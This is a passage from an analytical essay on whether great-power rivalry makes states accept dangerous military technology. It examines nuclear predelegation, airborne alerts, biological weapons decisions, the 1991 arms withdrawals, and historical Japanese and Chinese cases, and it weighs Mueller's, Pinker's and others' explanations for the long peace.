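Eisenhower gave commanders, in stages, advance permission to use nuclear weapons, known as predelegation. In the mid-1950s he approved it for the air defense of American territory. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions for attacks that left no time or no way to reach higher authorities, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

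This decision responded to a specific Soviet threat. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quotes instructions that describe the most likely situation as a nuclear first strike after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and the Pentagon.

Eisenhower and his advisers knew that a commander might misjudge the situation, so they wrote limits into the orders. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* includes an instruction to tell bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, had to confirm that an attack had happened and find that it could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Censors have removed much of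 both texts, so it is still unclear how many officers held this authority.

The National Security Archive adds that presidents were willing to make the use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers almost automatic, but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. They also saw predelegation partly as a way to make a catastrophic exchange less likely, so in their view they were choosing between two dangers.

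Predelegation has the clearest link to rivalry of these cases, since the orders make no sense without an enemy who might strike first. It also supports premise 3, because the danger fell over time. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe, which made it much harder for an officer to use a weapon without permission. Eisenhower had delegated the authority before the locks existed. Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept his instructions in force.

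The same fear of a surprise attack led Strategic Air Command to begin testing an airborne alert in 1958. B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs flew for about a day at a time so that Soviet missiles could not destroy them on the ground. From 1961 about a dozen were in the air at any time. That September American intelligence stopped believing in a missile gap, but the flights continued for more than six years afterward.

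Commanders knew that bombers sometimes crashed. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which completed most of its arming steps. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Five years later a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker over the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven airmen died, and the conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland.

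Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara tried to cancel the flights that year. Early-warning radars could now give the bombers time to take off, and the missiles in silos and submarines would survive an attack anyway. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day. On January 21, 1968, one of the four caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. One crewman died, and the conventional explosives in its bombs spread plutonium over the ice. Strategic Air Command stopped carrying nuclear weapons on these flights the next day.

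The Thule crash could have been much worse. The bomber was there to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that if the radar went silent, its crew could tell headquarters whether the Soviets had destroyed it. If the plane had hit the radar, or a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, American commanders would have had good reason to think a war had started.

Rivalry explains why the airborne alert began, but it had not eased when the alert ended in 1968. That year the United States was fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam, and in August Soviet tanks entered Prague. The flights stopped because they had become embarrassing and expensive and because missiles did the same job better. As with guncotton, a safer substitute made the dangerous option unnecessary. But the flights had continued for seven years after the first near-disaster, which suggests that the armed services can tolerate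 a known danger for a long time if they value the program.

### Two decisions about germ weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was intense at the time. The American program had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. In February 1970, Nixon extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its whole stockpile but continued research on defenses.

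The Nixon administration said it gave up biological weapons partly because they were unpredictable. A cloud of germs goes wherever the wind takes it, and a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. Germs also take days to make anyone sick, so they are little use in a battle that will be decided within hours. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter or answer a biological attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, and the United States had little to gain from that because it could afford hydrogen bombs.

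Nixon therefore gave up a weapon that he thought he didn't need. This fits the race models, in which a state has little reason to accept danger when winning would bring it little. It also doesn't contradict premise 1, which requires only that rivals punish states that fall behind in useful technology. A harder test of the premise would be a state giving up something that its generals considered essential.

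Domestic politics probably helped. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but the incident made voters suspicious of biological weapons too. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the toxin decision to one man, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised several federal agencies. That may overstate his role, but an outside scientist could at least reach the president's staff. Tucker's study of both decisions in *International Security* also examines their unintended consequences.

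The Soviet Union faced almost the same choice and made the opposite decision. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provides for no inspections. Within two years Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but secretly worked on weapons. Biopreparat and military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used genetic engineering to make germs resist antibiotics.

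On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died, most of whom had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, who led the regional Communist Party at the time, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Anyone working at the laboratory knew that inhaled anthrax kills, but the Soviet government had still put it in a city. The Soviet biological weapons program expanded after the accident.

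It's less clear that rivalry was the reason. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues were sure the Americans were cheating too. He believed this until December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found them abandoned or converted to other work. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, has argued that double agents working for the FBI encouraged the mistake by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American program. As in the missile gap, a government may have built weapons in response to a rival buildup that wasn't happening.

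But Soviet biologists also had a selfish reason to promote the program. Stalin's government had suppressed genetics for years, which left the country far behind the West in molecular biology, and a weapons project was a good way to get money and equipment to catch up. The American renunciation could have made the program more attractive, since a secret weapon is worth more if the other side has stopped working on it. The Soviet choice resembles the gamble that Stafford and colleagues expect from a laggard in a very hostile rivalry.

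The United States and the Soviet Union shared the same rivalry, had signed the same treaty and held large nuclear arsenals, so none of these can explain why the American program stopped and the Soviet one expanded. The countries differed in what each believed about the other and in who could object. American newspapers could report on dead sheep, while the families in Sverdlovsk could not learn why their relatives had died. Rivalry may well have been necessary for the Soviet program, but it was not enough to keep the American one going.

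### The withdrawals of 1991

If rivalry makes states accept danger, they should become more careful when it fades. The end of the Cold War was the best test of this. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced changes to the American nuclear arsenal that he was making without a treaty. He was withdrawing most tactical weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, and taking many long-range ones off alert. *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) recounts that he also canceled work on mobile intercontinental missiles and on a new short-range missile for bombers.

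The table combines that account with figures from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* and the US government's declassified stockpile totals.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers on alert | Part of the force, loaded and ready to take off | None, for the first time since 1957 |
| Minuteman II missiles on alert | 450 | None |
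| Ground-launched tactical weapons | About 2,100 | None in the field |
| All US warheads | About 21,400 in 1990 | About 13,700 in 1992 |

Mikhail Gorbachev answered on October 5 with similar cuts. He promised to take the Soviet Union's heavy bombers and 503 of its long-range missiles off alert, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended the promises for Russia the following January. Outside estimates put the Soviet stockpile at more than 30,000 warheads in 1990 but differ on how quickly it fell. NTI, an organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says the two sides together withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. Neither government could check this, because the promises were not legally binding and did not provide for inspections.

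This is the best single piece of evidence for premise 7. Within two years of the fall of the Berlin Wall, both governments gave up postures they had defended as essential for decades. The removal of the SRAM-A, an older American bomber missile, shows the change. Engineers had warned since the 1970s that its warhead might be dangerous in a fire, but the Air Force kept the missile on alert bombers until June 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered it removed.

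Easing rivalry was only one of the reasons. In August 1991 hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Bush urgently wanted Soviet tactical weapons moved out of the republics and into secure storage before someone lost control of them, and he offered American cuts partly to get Soviet cuts in return. This new danger pushed both governments toward caution as the old one faded. The bombers' alert was also easier to give up because missiles had long since taken over much of its role.

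But much of the danger remained. The newer American missiles in silos and many Russian ones stayed ready to launch within minutes, and still are. Leaders gave up weapons that lost their purpose when Soviet armies left central Europe, but they were slower to give up the ability to retaliate quickly.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

In a much older case, Japan seems at first to have given up the gun once its wars were over, a story the writer Noel Perrin popularized in 1979. Japanese warlords adopted the matchlock gun within a few years of its arrival, traditionally dated to 1543, and by the 1590s gunners made up about 30 percent of their armies. The Tokugawa family defeated its last serious rivals in 1615 and crushed a large rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, after which Japan had no serious civil war for more than two centuries.

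Most recent scholars say Tokugawa Japan did not give up guns. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites an estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation during the period. Peasants, who needed licenses, used them to hunt and to scare deer and boar away from crops. Samurai turned shooting into a martial art, and eight schools produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621 alone. Enomoto also treats the widespread belief that strict Japanese gun control goes back centuries as a myth.

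The rulers did restrict guns, but because they feared rebellion, not because a gun might injure its owner. They had recently beaten powerful lords whose loyalty they doubted, and the country was full of unemployed warriors. In 1607 they made one town the only authorized center of gun and gunpowder production. They later paid its gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that none would be tempted to sell to a lord in secret.

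Guns also changed little, and here the peace probably does matter. But gunsmiths in Sakai, a major center, still made 3,883 guns in 1653, 15 years after the Shimabara rebellion ended. Output fell sharply only toward the end of the century, to about 500 a year by one of Galindo García's figures and below 50 by another. The steepest drops followed new restrictions in 1657 and the 1680s. These rules kept gunsmiths from finding customers, which would have discouraged them from improving their guns even if Japan had been at war. But a government at war is unlikely to have imposed such rules, so the effect of peace is hard to separate from the effect of the restrictions it made possible.

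### The Qing peace

China is a clearer example. In *Ways of War*, Tonio Andrade, a historian at Emory University, argues that China kept up with the West militarily well into the 18th century. The Ming general Qi Jiguang, for instance, drilled musketeers some 40 years before Europeans seem to have used the same techniques. Historians used to say that China fell behind in guns soon after Europeans acquired them in the 14th century, but Andrade says it did so only during what he calls the Great Qing Peace, from about 1760 to 1839, when the Qing dynasty so dominated its region that China had probably the least warlike period in its history. Britain then beat China easily in the First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842.

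Andrade stresses how often states fight, while Hoffman stresses how much a ruler could gain by winning. An emperor whose neighbors were too weak to challenge him had little to gain by improving his cannons. For centuries, China's most dangerous enemies had been mounted nomads, against whom early guns were not much use. But Hoffman also assumes that rulers learn from fighting, so in both accounts a long peace means fewer improvements.

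One objection is that the period was not very peaceful, since after 1760 the Qing fought in Burma, Vietnam and Nepal and spent years suppressing the White Lotus rebellion. Andrade admits that there were many wars and rebellions and says he means the period was only relatively peaceful. He would presumably reply that none of these opponents had better guns than the Qing army, so none forced it to change. That seems right, but it implies that the pressure to change depends on the quality of the opponent and that the number of wars is a poor measure of it.

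Another objection is that Britain was industrializing. Its steamships and precisely bored cannons came out of workshops that China did not have, so a more warlike China might have lost anyway. Andrade thinks China's peace was perhaps the more important cause, but Britain industrialized during the same decades, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The Japanese and Chinese cases both support the idea that secure states put less effort into weapons. They provide very little evidence about risk, since no one in either case rejected guns because they might burst. They also show how premise 7 could mislead a government about its own position. No neighbor threatened the Qing, so in that sense the pressure on them had fallen, but a distant state was getting stronger throughout, and the Qing discovered this only when that state's navy arrived.

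### Danger without war

The Cold War cases are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that rivalry matters only when states fight, because the absence of war between the superpowers did not make either government cautious. Apart from some Soviet pilots who secretly flew against Americans over Korea, the two never fought each other directly. Yet in those four decades one or both of them gave officers in the field authority to use nuclear weapons, flew hydrogen bombs over their allies' villages and produced anthrax in a city. Whether nuclear weapons caused the peace is a separate dispute that does not affect this point.

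Defenders of the reply are right, though, that these governments were preparing for a war. Eisenhower's instructions describe the first minutes of such a war. The alert bombers flew because officers thought Soviet missiles might arrive that day. When both sides stopped expecting such an attack around 1990, they withdrew thousands of weapons within months. On this evidence, the number of wars is the wrong measure, and premise 7 is more plausible as a claim about what leaders fear.

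Fear doesn't explain everything, though. Nixon gave up germ weapons, and McNamara tried to end the airborne alert, while fear was still strong. Germ weapons and the alert both offered little that missiles did not already provide. By contrast, the Soviet biological program survived the thaw of the late 1980s, and Yeltsin formally ended it only in 1992. Secrecy protected it, as did the many people whose jobs depended on it. Leaders seem most willing to refuse a risk when they think the weapon is of little use and outsiders can complain.

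### What the choice of cases leaves out

These cases are famous because something frightening happened or nearly did. Nixon's decision is well known partly because he announced it in a speech. Weapons programs that a committee quietly canceled because the prototype was unsafe get little attention. If such cancellations were common, even in the worst years of the Cold War, a list of well-known cases makes rivalry look more dangerous than it was.

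Secrecy also biases the list, in a direction that's harder to guess. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, but there is no comparable Soviet list. Most of the detailed evidence about motives is also American, and it comes from documents that officials chose to declassify, often after decades of requests and with the most sensitive passages blacked out. Historians of the Soviet program rely heavily on people who left it and may have reasons to exaggerate.

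The cases are also less independent than they look, because most of them come from a single rivalry between two states over less than fifty years. The same fear of surprise attack motivated both predelegation and the airborne alert. Another pair of rivals might have behaved differently. India and Pakistan, for example, have had nuclear weapons for decades and are thought to have stored many of their warheads separately from the missiles for much of that time.

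A fairer test would list every weapon that a government considered in some period, including those it dropped, and record what its experts said about the dangers of each before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could then see whether the government accepted more danger in years when it felt more threatened. The test would still miss any disaster that left nobody alive to study it, as Trinity would have in 1945 if the physicists had been wrong that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

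## Explanations of why the great powers stopped fighting one another

If fear leads states to take risks with technology, it matters why major war stopped. Two countries may stay at peace because neither would think of attacking, like the United States and Canada, or because each expects the other to destroy it with missiles if it attacks. War statistics look the same in both cases, but only in the first can the countries safely ignore each other's weapons. Premise 7 therefore depends on the cause of the peace as well as its length.

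### How war lost its respectability

John Mueller argues that the great powers stopped fighting one another because people changed their minds about war. He set out the case in *Retreat from Doomsday* and updated it in *The Stupidity of War* (Mueller, 2021). Before 1914, respected Europeans praised war openly. Émile Zola said that "war is life itself," and Igor Stravinsky thought it necessary for human progress. When the writer Norman Angell took up the antiwar cause, friends warned him that people would think him a crank. After 1918, hardly any serious writer in Europe or North America praised war this way. Mueller compares the change to the end of dueling and slavery, which people had also accepted for centuries before coming to see them as absurd or disgraceful.

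Mueller doesn't think the slaughter of the First World War can explain the change by itself. By Frederick the Great's estimate, Prussia lost a ninth of its population in the Seven Years War, a larger share than almost any country lost in the wars of the 20th century, yet Europeans went on fighting. The new element in 1914 was an organized peace movement. Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian noblewoman, had published a best-selling antiwar novel in 1889, and peace societies and congresses had followed. The movement failed to prevent the war, but Mueller thinks it prepared people to draw a different lesson from the slaughter.

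The Second World War is a problem for this theory, because it began only 21 years after the First World War had supposedly turned Europeans against war. Mueller answers that Japan had barely taken part in the first war and that many Japanese still admired war. In Germany, he argues, only Hitler wanted a European war, and without him it would probably not have happened. Many historians agree that Hitler was indispensable. But if one man could start such a war on a continent that had turned against war, widespread aversion to war offers little protection, and a cautious government has good reason to keep its weapons up to date.

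If Mueller is right about attitudes to war, the pressure to arm should have fallen. A leader who doesn't expect an attack loses little by letting a rival get a new weapon first, and can wait to adopt it until engineers have made it safe. Mueller doesn't discuss safety in these terms, but he draws a similar conclusion about armies. He argued in *Embracing Threatlessness* (Mueller, 2016) that the United States faces few threats that require much military preparation, and five years later he suggested that it might do better to copy Costa Rica, which abolished its armed forces in the late 1940s.

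But he doesn't expect rivalry to disappear. When dueling ended, he notes, men could insult each other more freely because nobody would challenge them to a fight. States may similarly feel freer now to seize small pieces of territory, impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks and meddle in civil wars. This could increase some technological risks, since a government might release a cyberweapon that it would have held back if the victim were likely to respond with an invasion.

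### The nuclear peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 "the long peace" in a 1986 article of that name. He gave several reasons, including the fear of nuclear war and the invention of reconnaissance satellites, which made a surprise attack harder to prepare. Kenneth Waltz put more emphasis on nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that a state has little to gain from conquest if the victim can destroy its cities, and that a gradual spread of the weapons might therefore make war less likely.

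Nuclear weapons are a natural explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other during the Cold War. The two states were hostile, had huge armies, and went through repeated crises over Berlin and Cuba. Nuclear weapons were the most obvious difference between their rivalry and earlier ones.

Mueller thinks there was no Soviet attack for nuclear weapons to deter. Soviet leaders had just survived the Second World War, and Eisenhower, who flew to Moscow in 1945, remembered seeing almost everything destroyed from the Volga westward. Communist doctrine also led them to expect victory through revolutions inside capitalist countries, so an invasion would have risked everything for a victory they thought would come anyway. *War Is on the Rocks* (Mueller, 2021) cites Robert Jervis, who wrote that the Soviet archives had revealed no serious plans for an unprovoked attack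 on Western Europe. It also cites Vojtech Mastny, who found that every war scenario of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, assumed that NATO would attack first.

This is good evidence that the Soviet Union was not waiting for a chance to invade, but weaker evidence that deterrence did nothing, because the planners wrote these scenarios knowing that the United States could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Mueller says the burden of proof is on those who credit deterrence. But his own claim also depends on what would have happened without the bomb, which nobody can observe. Nuclear weapons could also have prevented a war that neither side was planning, by making leaders on both sides more careful once a crisis had begun.

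If nuclear weapons did keep the peace, then the peace depends on a technology that could destroy the countries it protects. States would have to live with that danger and keep up with any invention that might make their own weapons useless. Waltz thought keeping up was fairly easy, because a state needs only enough warheads to retaliate after a surprise attack and doesn't have to match its rival's numbers. On his view, a nuclear power can safely ignore most improvements in its rival's forces. But if the rival found a reliable way to track submarines or shoot down missiles, the state might lose its ability to retaliate, and it would have strong reason to deploy a countermeasure before testing it properly. The nuclear explanation therefore implies weak pressure to adopt most new weapons and very strong pressure to adopt the few that preserve a state's ability to retaliate.

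An episode from the Cuban missile crisis illustrates the danger of nuclear war. In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines toward Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy, which did not know about the torpedoes, found the submarines and dropped grenades and practice depth charges. The submariners could not contact Moscow while submerged, and some thought they were under real attack. Temperatures inside had passed 100 degrees Fahrenheit. According to a radio officer on one submarine, its commander lost his temper and ordered the crew to launch the nuclear torpedo, but another officer objected.

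Mueller considers the story closer to comedy than to near-catastrophe. Two other officers had to agree to a launch, and the man responsible for the torpedo was supposed to assemble it for combat only on orders from Moscow. He thinks that even if the torpedo had exploded, Kennedy would have realized it was a mistake and Khrushchev would have quickly confirmed it. He also cites the historian Evan Luard, who studied wars since 1400 and found none that began by accident.

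Mueller is probably right that several things would have had to go wrong. But most of Luard's wars took place before anyone could destroy a fleet with one torpedo, so they may be weak evidence about nuclear accidents. The safeguards also depended on exhausted men following procedure while they believed that someone was trying to sink them. Whether the two governments gained anything by running such risks depends on whether nuclear weapons kept the peace, and Mueller argues that they didn't.

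### Arming against a war that nobody wanted

The Cold War arms race is a serious difficulty for Mueller's theory. If the leading states had turned against major war by 1945, they should have felt little pressure to prepare for one. Yet the American defense budget quadrupled after the Korean War began. Mueller estimates that the United States spent up to $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and delivery systems, enough by one calculation to buy everything in the country except the land.

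He argues that both sides exaggerated the threat and that the Korean War was the turning point. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South because he expected a quick, easy victory, and he warned the North Koreans not to count on Soviet help if it went badly. President Truman saw the invasion as proof that Communists "will now use armed invasion and war" to conquer independent countries. In August 1950, 57 percent of Americans told pollsters that World War III had already started. The defense analyst Bernard Brodie reported that late that year the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought general war in Europe was two or three weeks away.

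Each side saw the other's weapons as a sign of hostile intentions and built more of its own. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and Jervis considers it tragic. Mueller calls it a farce, since neither government had any wish to attack the other. Thomas Schelling of Harvard organized an elaborate crisis game that failed to produce a believable way for a war to start, but officials stayed just as worried.

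President Eisenhower is the most revealing case because he didn't share the alarm. In 1954 his press secretary recorded him as saying that the Soviet Union was not seeking a general war and would not for a long time, if ever. Five years later, after hearing a gloomy report on the Soviet threat, he asked the National Security Council to record "a minority report of one." But he never made the argument forcefully in public, and the buildup continued. He also gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. A leader can evidently think a major war very unlikely and still accept serious dangers in preparing for it, either because even a small chance is frightening enough or because the armed services and Congress want the weapons.

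Mueller's answer is a plausible account of the arms race, and the imaginary bomber and missile gaps support it. But it weakens premise 7, because if both sides could lose the desire to fight and still fear each other for four decades, the pressure to arm can long outlast that desire. Mueller wants leaders to stop exaggerating threats, which may be excellent advice, but the history he recounts suggests they won't take it. After the Cuban crisis, he reports, Soviet officials concluded that they had lost because they had too few nuclear weapons. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, began a massive buildup that the country could hardly afford.

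In Waltz's theory, states prepare for war because no world government protects them. According to the Independent Institute, an American think tank, Mueller replies that this reasoning applies only where people accept violence as a way of settling disputes. The long peace between the superpowers seems to support Mueller's view, though Waltz's theory better explains their military budgets.

The end of the Cold War gives Mueller better support. In *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth* (Mueller, 2020), he points out that the hostility ended when Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the goal of worldwide revolution, although the balance of nuclear forces had hardly changed. The withdrawals of 1991 followed that change in Soviet aims. This suggests that leaders relax when they believe a particular rival no longer threatens them, and that a general dislike of war may not be enough.

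### Pinker's longer list of causes

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, treated the decline of major war as part of a broader decline in violence. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he argued that murder, judicial torture, slavery, dueling and many other kinds of violence had also fallen over the centuries. He used Gaddis's name for the postwar period, the Long Peace, and much of his evidence for it concerns the absence of certain kinds of war. The great powers had not fought one another since 1953 at the latest, the countries of Western Europe had not fought one another since 1945, and recognized states had almost stopped disappearing through conquest. He contrasted this with Jack Levy's record of great power wars, in which great powers were fighting one another in most years of the 1500s and 1600s.

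Pinker agrees with Mueller that ideas matter, but he wants a theory with "more explanatory muscle" than the claim that countries stopped fighting because they became less warlike. Mueller replies that ideas sometimes change without any material cause. Slavery, for example, declined in the 19th century even though the Atlantic slave trade was entering what was probably its most profitable period. This is a good answer to the view that ideas only follow economic interests, but it doesn't help a government judge whether the peace will last, because without knowing why attitudes changed, no one can say what would change them back.

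Pinker attributes the Long Peace to trade, membership in international organizations, the United Nations' ban on wars of aggression, democracy, and a humanism that values individual lives above national glory. He doubts that nuclear weapons contributed much, partly because non-nuclear states have often defied nuclear ones, as Argentina did when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

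Pinker also said repeatedly in the book that the decline might not continue. This makes his theory less comforting than Mueller's for anyone worried about risky technology. Governments can raise tariffs, leave organizations and abandon democracy within a few years, but developing a major weapon can take longer. A state that believed Pinker might therefore keep developing new weapons during peacetime as insurance, though it would have less reason to cut corners than a state that expected an attack soon.

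### Trade and democracy

The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal argue that democracy, trade and shared institutions each make war less likely. If democracies don't fear one another, they have no military reason to rush to develop a technology when another democracy gets ahead. The United States, for example, never built nuclear weapons out of fear of Britain's. But this has little bearing on American rivalry with China or Russia, where the danger of a reckless race seems greatest.

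Democracies and autocracies trade with each other, so trade could restrain rivals that democracy does not, at least while both sides expect the trade to continue. Trade may do less to slow a race for technologies that are valuable in commerce as well as in war.

Mueller thinks the desire for peace led to trade and international institutions, rather than the reverse. He argues that France and Germany began the coal and steel community that became the European Union because they already wanted peace, just as people made traffic rules because they did not want to die on the road. If he is right, trade and institutions could weaken without bringing war back, and a tariff dispute would be a poor reason to speed up a weapons program. The two explanations are hard to separate because countries that want peace tend to trade, and trade gives them another reason to want peace.

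### American power

Another group of scholars and officials argues that the United States has kept the peace by being stronger than every other country. Mueller quotes John Ikenberry of Princeton, who calls the United States the "guarantor of the world order." He also quotes Jake Sullivan, a foreign policy adviser in the Obama White House, who credits American statecraft with preventing war between major powers since 1945. American protection reassures allies, so they have less need for weapons that would frighten their neighbors. Three political scientists whose work Mueller discusses worry that Japan and South Korea might get nuclear weapons if the United States withdrew.

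This explanation bears most directly on risky technology. If American power restrains both allies and rivals, the pressure to arm should return as power spreads to other countries. Consistent with this, Milner and Solstad found that technology spread faster when states were more equal in power, although their data mostly cover civilian technology.

Mueller doubts that the United States was necessary to keep the peace among the great powers. Nobody in France or Germany seems to have proposed another war between them since 1945, and it's hard to believe that American troops are the reason. The Europeans also asked the United States to protect them, and it was reluctant at first. In the late 1970s the United States mostly stood aside while ten countries, including Angola, Ethiopia and Nicaragua, joined the Communist camp. No major war followed, and most of the ten soon became burdens on the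 Soviet Union.

American superiority cannot explain the whole peace, because the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons by the 1970s and the two still didn't fight. But it could explain why some allies never built nuclear weapons. If American protection kept Japan and South Korea from building them, withdrawing it could start a nuclear arms race in East Asia, even if Mueller is right that it would not start a war.

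### Luck

The great powers may have gone several decades without fighting one another partly by chance, because wars that drew in nearly all of them were rare even before 1945. *Is War in Decline?* (Fazal, 2025) notes that some critics object to the decline thesis on statistical grounds, but concludes that great-power war has declined since 1945, while war in general has not necessarily done so.

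If the great powers have avoided war by luck, the risk of major war is roughly what it always was, and so is the danger of falling behind militarily. Leaders can't observe the underlying risk, so they might wrongly infer from years of peace that it had fallen, and be cautious about new technology for that reason. A single serious crisis might end that caution, and governments that had put off modernizing their forces for years would then rush to do so.

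### What Mueller and Pinker said about Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, started a large war between European states, the kind that Mueller and Pinker had said was disappearing. It was not a major war as defined here, because Ukraine is not a great power.

Mueller conceded very little after Russia invaded Ukraine. In *The Upside of Putin's Delusions* (Mueller, 2022), published that August, he predicted that the invasion would strengthen the aversion to war. Russia had suffered heavy casualties, economic losses and isolation, and the invasion had led Sweden and Finland to apply to join NATO, so he expected other rulers to become more "trigger shy." He also wrote that there had been only three other interstate wars in the previous 30 years. A year earlier, using the same definition, he had counted four, including the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan,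 which he now omitted without explanation.

He held to this view as the war went on. "I don't think the trend has been reversed," he said in *Rewind and Reconnoiter* (Mueller, 2024), because he saw no sign that war was becoming more attractive to other countries. His *Vita and Bibliography* (2026) lists an April 2025 paper making "the case against overreaction" in military policy toward China, which suggests he still thinks Americans exaggerate foreign threats.

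Mueller was right that the invasion went badly for Russia, and the great powers have still not fought one another. His prediction about other rulers has been less accurate. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts eight interstate conflicts in 2025, the most in data going back to 1946, and SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, describes a resurgence of large wars between technologically advanced states. Some of the eight were small, and one bad year doesn't prove that attitudes have changed. But Mueller cited decades without a European war as evidence that people had turned against war, then predicted that a European war would turn them against it even more. His theory would be easier to test if he said how many new wars would count against it.

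Pinker, who responded to the invasion within a week in *Is Russia's war with Ukraine the end of the Long Peace?* (Pinker, 2022), conceded more. Evangelicals Now's *Pinker's 'progress'* (2022) reports that he admitted the invasion had "brutally halted" the Long Peace. Three of his five causes of peace had applied to Russia and did not stop it from invading: it traded with the world, belonged to international organizations and was subject to the ban on aggression. The other two, democracy and humanism, were largely missing there, so he could still argue that they help prevent war.

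In October 2022, Steven Pinker told the *Financial Times* that he had raised his estimate of how much conquest appeals to political leaders. He had thought it "had gone the way of human sacrifice and slave auctions" (Mance, 2022). He still considered Vladimir Putin an anachronism and believed that the forces that had reduced war were still operating. He said the year's battle deaths were not on track to undo the progress since the 1980s, although escalation could change that.

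By early 2025, Pinker's account of war deaths was bleaker. Protothema's *Are we living in the worst era in human history* quotes him as saying that the wars in Ukraine, Ethiopia, Sudan and Gaza had erased 30 years of progress, returning the world to where it was in the early 1990s, though it was still better off than in the four decades before that. In *How the world left Steven Pinker behind* (McRedmond, 2025), he says that progress is the combined result of people solving problems, not a force or a direction. This is consistent with his 2011 warning, and it gives governments little reason to count on the peace lasting.

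Pinker also told the *Financial Times* that a third world war was unlikely but "a possibility that we have to prepare for." He may have meant diplomacy as much as weapons, since he favors promises not to strike first and, eventually, nuclear disarmament. Most governments near Russia have prepared by buying weapons. Mueller counts this among Putin's failures, noting that Ukraine is far more militarized, and NATO better armed and more hostile to Russia, than before. Mueller may well be right that the invasion made Europeans hate war more, but it also gave them a reason to arm quickly.

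## Statistical tests of the decline of war

Statisticians have compared the period since 1945 with earlier centuries to test whether the great powers have avoided fighting each other mostly by luck. They disagree, partly because they count different things and partly because the largest wars are so rare that 80 years could pass without one by chance.

### What to count

Great powers have fought each other less and less often since the 1500s, but as Brian Tse pointed out in a 2018 talk, the wars they did fight became more damaging until 1945. Someone looking at the record in 1945 could have concluded either that war was dying out or that it was getting worse.

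Deaths are also hard to compare across centuries because the world's population has grown so much. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use estimates of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in 8th-century China and 73 million for the Second World War. But the rebellion killed about 5 percent of everyone alive at the time, and the world war about 3 percent. Scaled to the population of 2015, the rebellion would have killed about 390 million people and the world war about 230 million.

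The ranking also depends on how accurate the 13 million figure is. It comes from Chinese tax censuses, whose totals may have fallen after the rebellion because fewer officials were left to count people. Cirillo and Taleb think the true figure could be a tenth as large, in which case the Second World War was much worse on either measure.

Pinker prefers deaths per head, which better reflect an ordinary person's risk of dying in a war. Cirillo and Taleb side with the critic Robert Epstein, who asked why anyone should be content with only a relative decrease. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that dividing by world population makes sense as a model of war only if extra people anywhere make wars everywhere deadlier, so that doubling Canada's population, for example, would make a war in Yemen more violent. Because population has grown so fast, deaths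 per head would nearly always fall even if wars had stayed the same.

Counting wars raises a similar problem. If the number of states triples, the number of pairs of states grows about ninefold, so the rate of war per pair can drop sharply while the number of wars stays the same. Clauset objects to the per-pair rate too, because most pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, were never going to fight.

The most useful figure for the argument about risky technology would be the chance that a given great power will fight a major war in the next decade or two, because its leaders have to plan for that. Nobody can observe this chance directly, and most researchers instead estimate related quantities, such as how often wars of any kind begin or how many people each war kills.

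### A few wars do most of the killing

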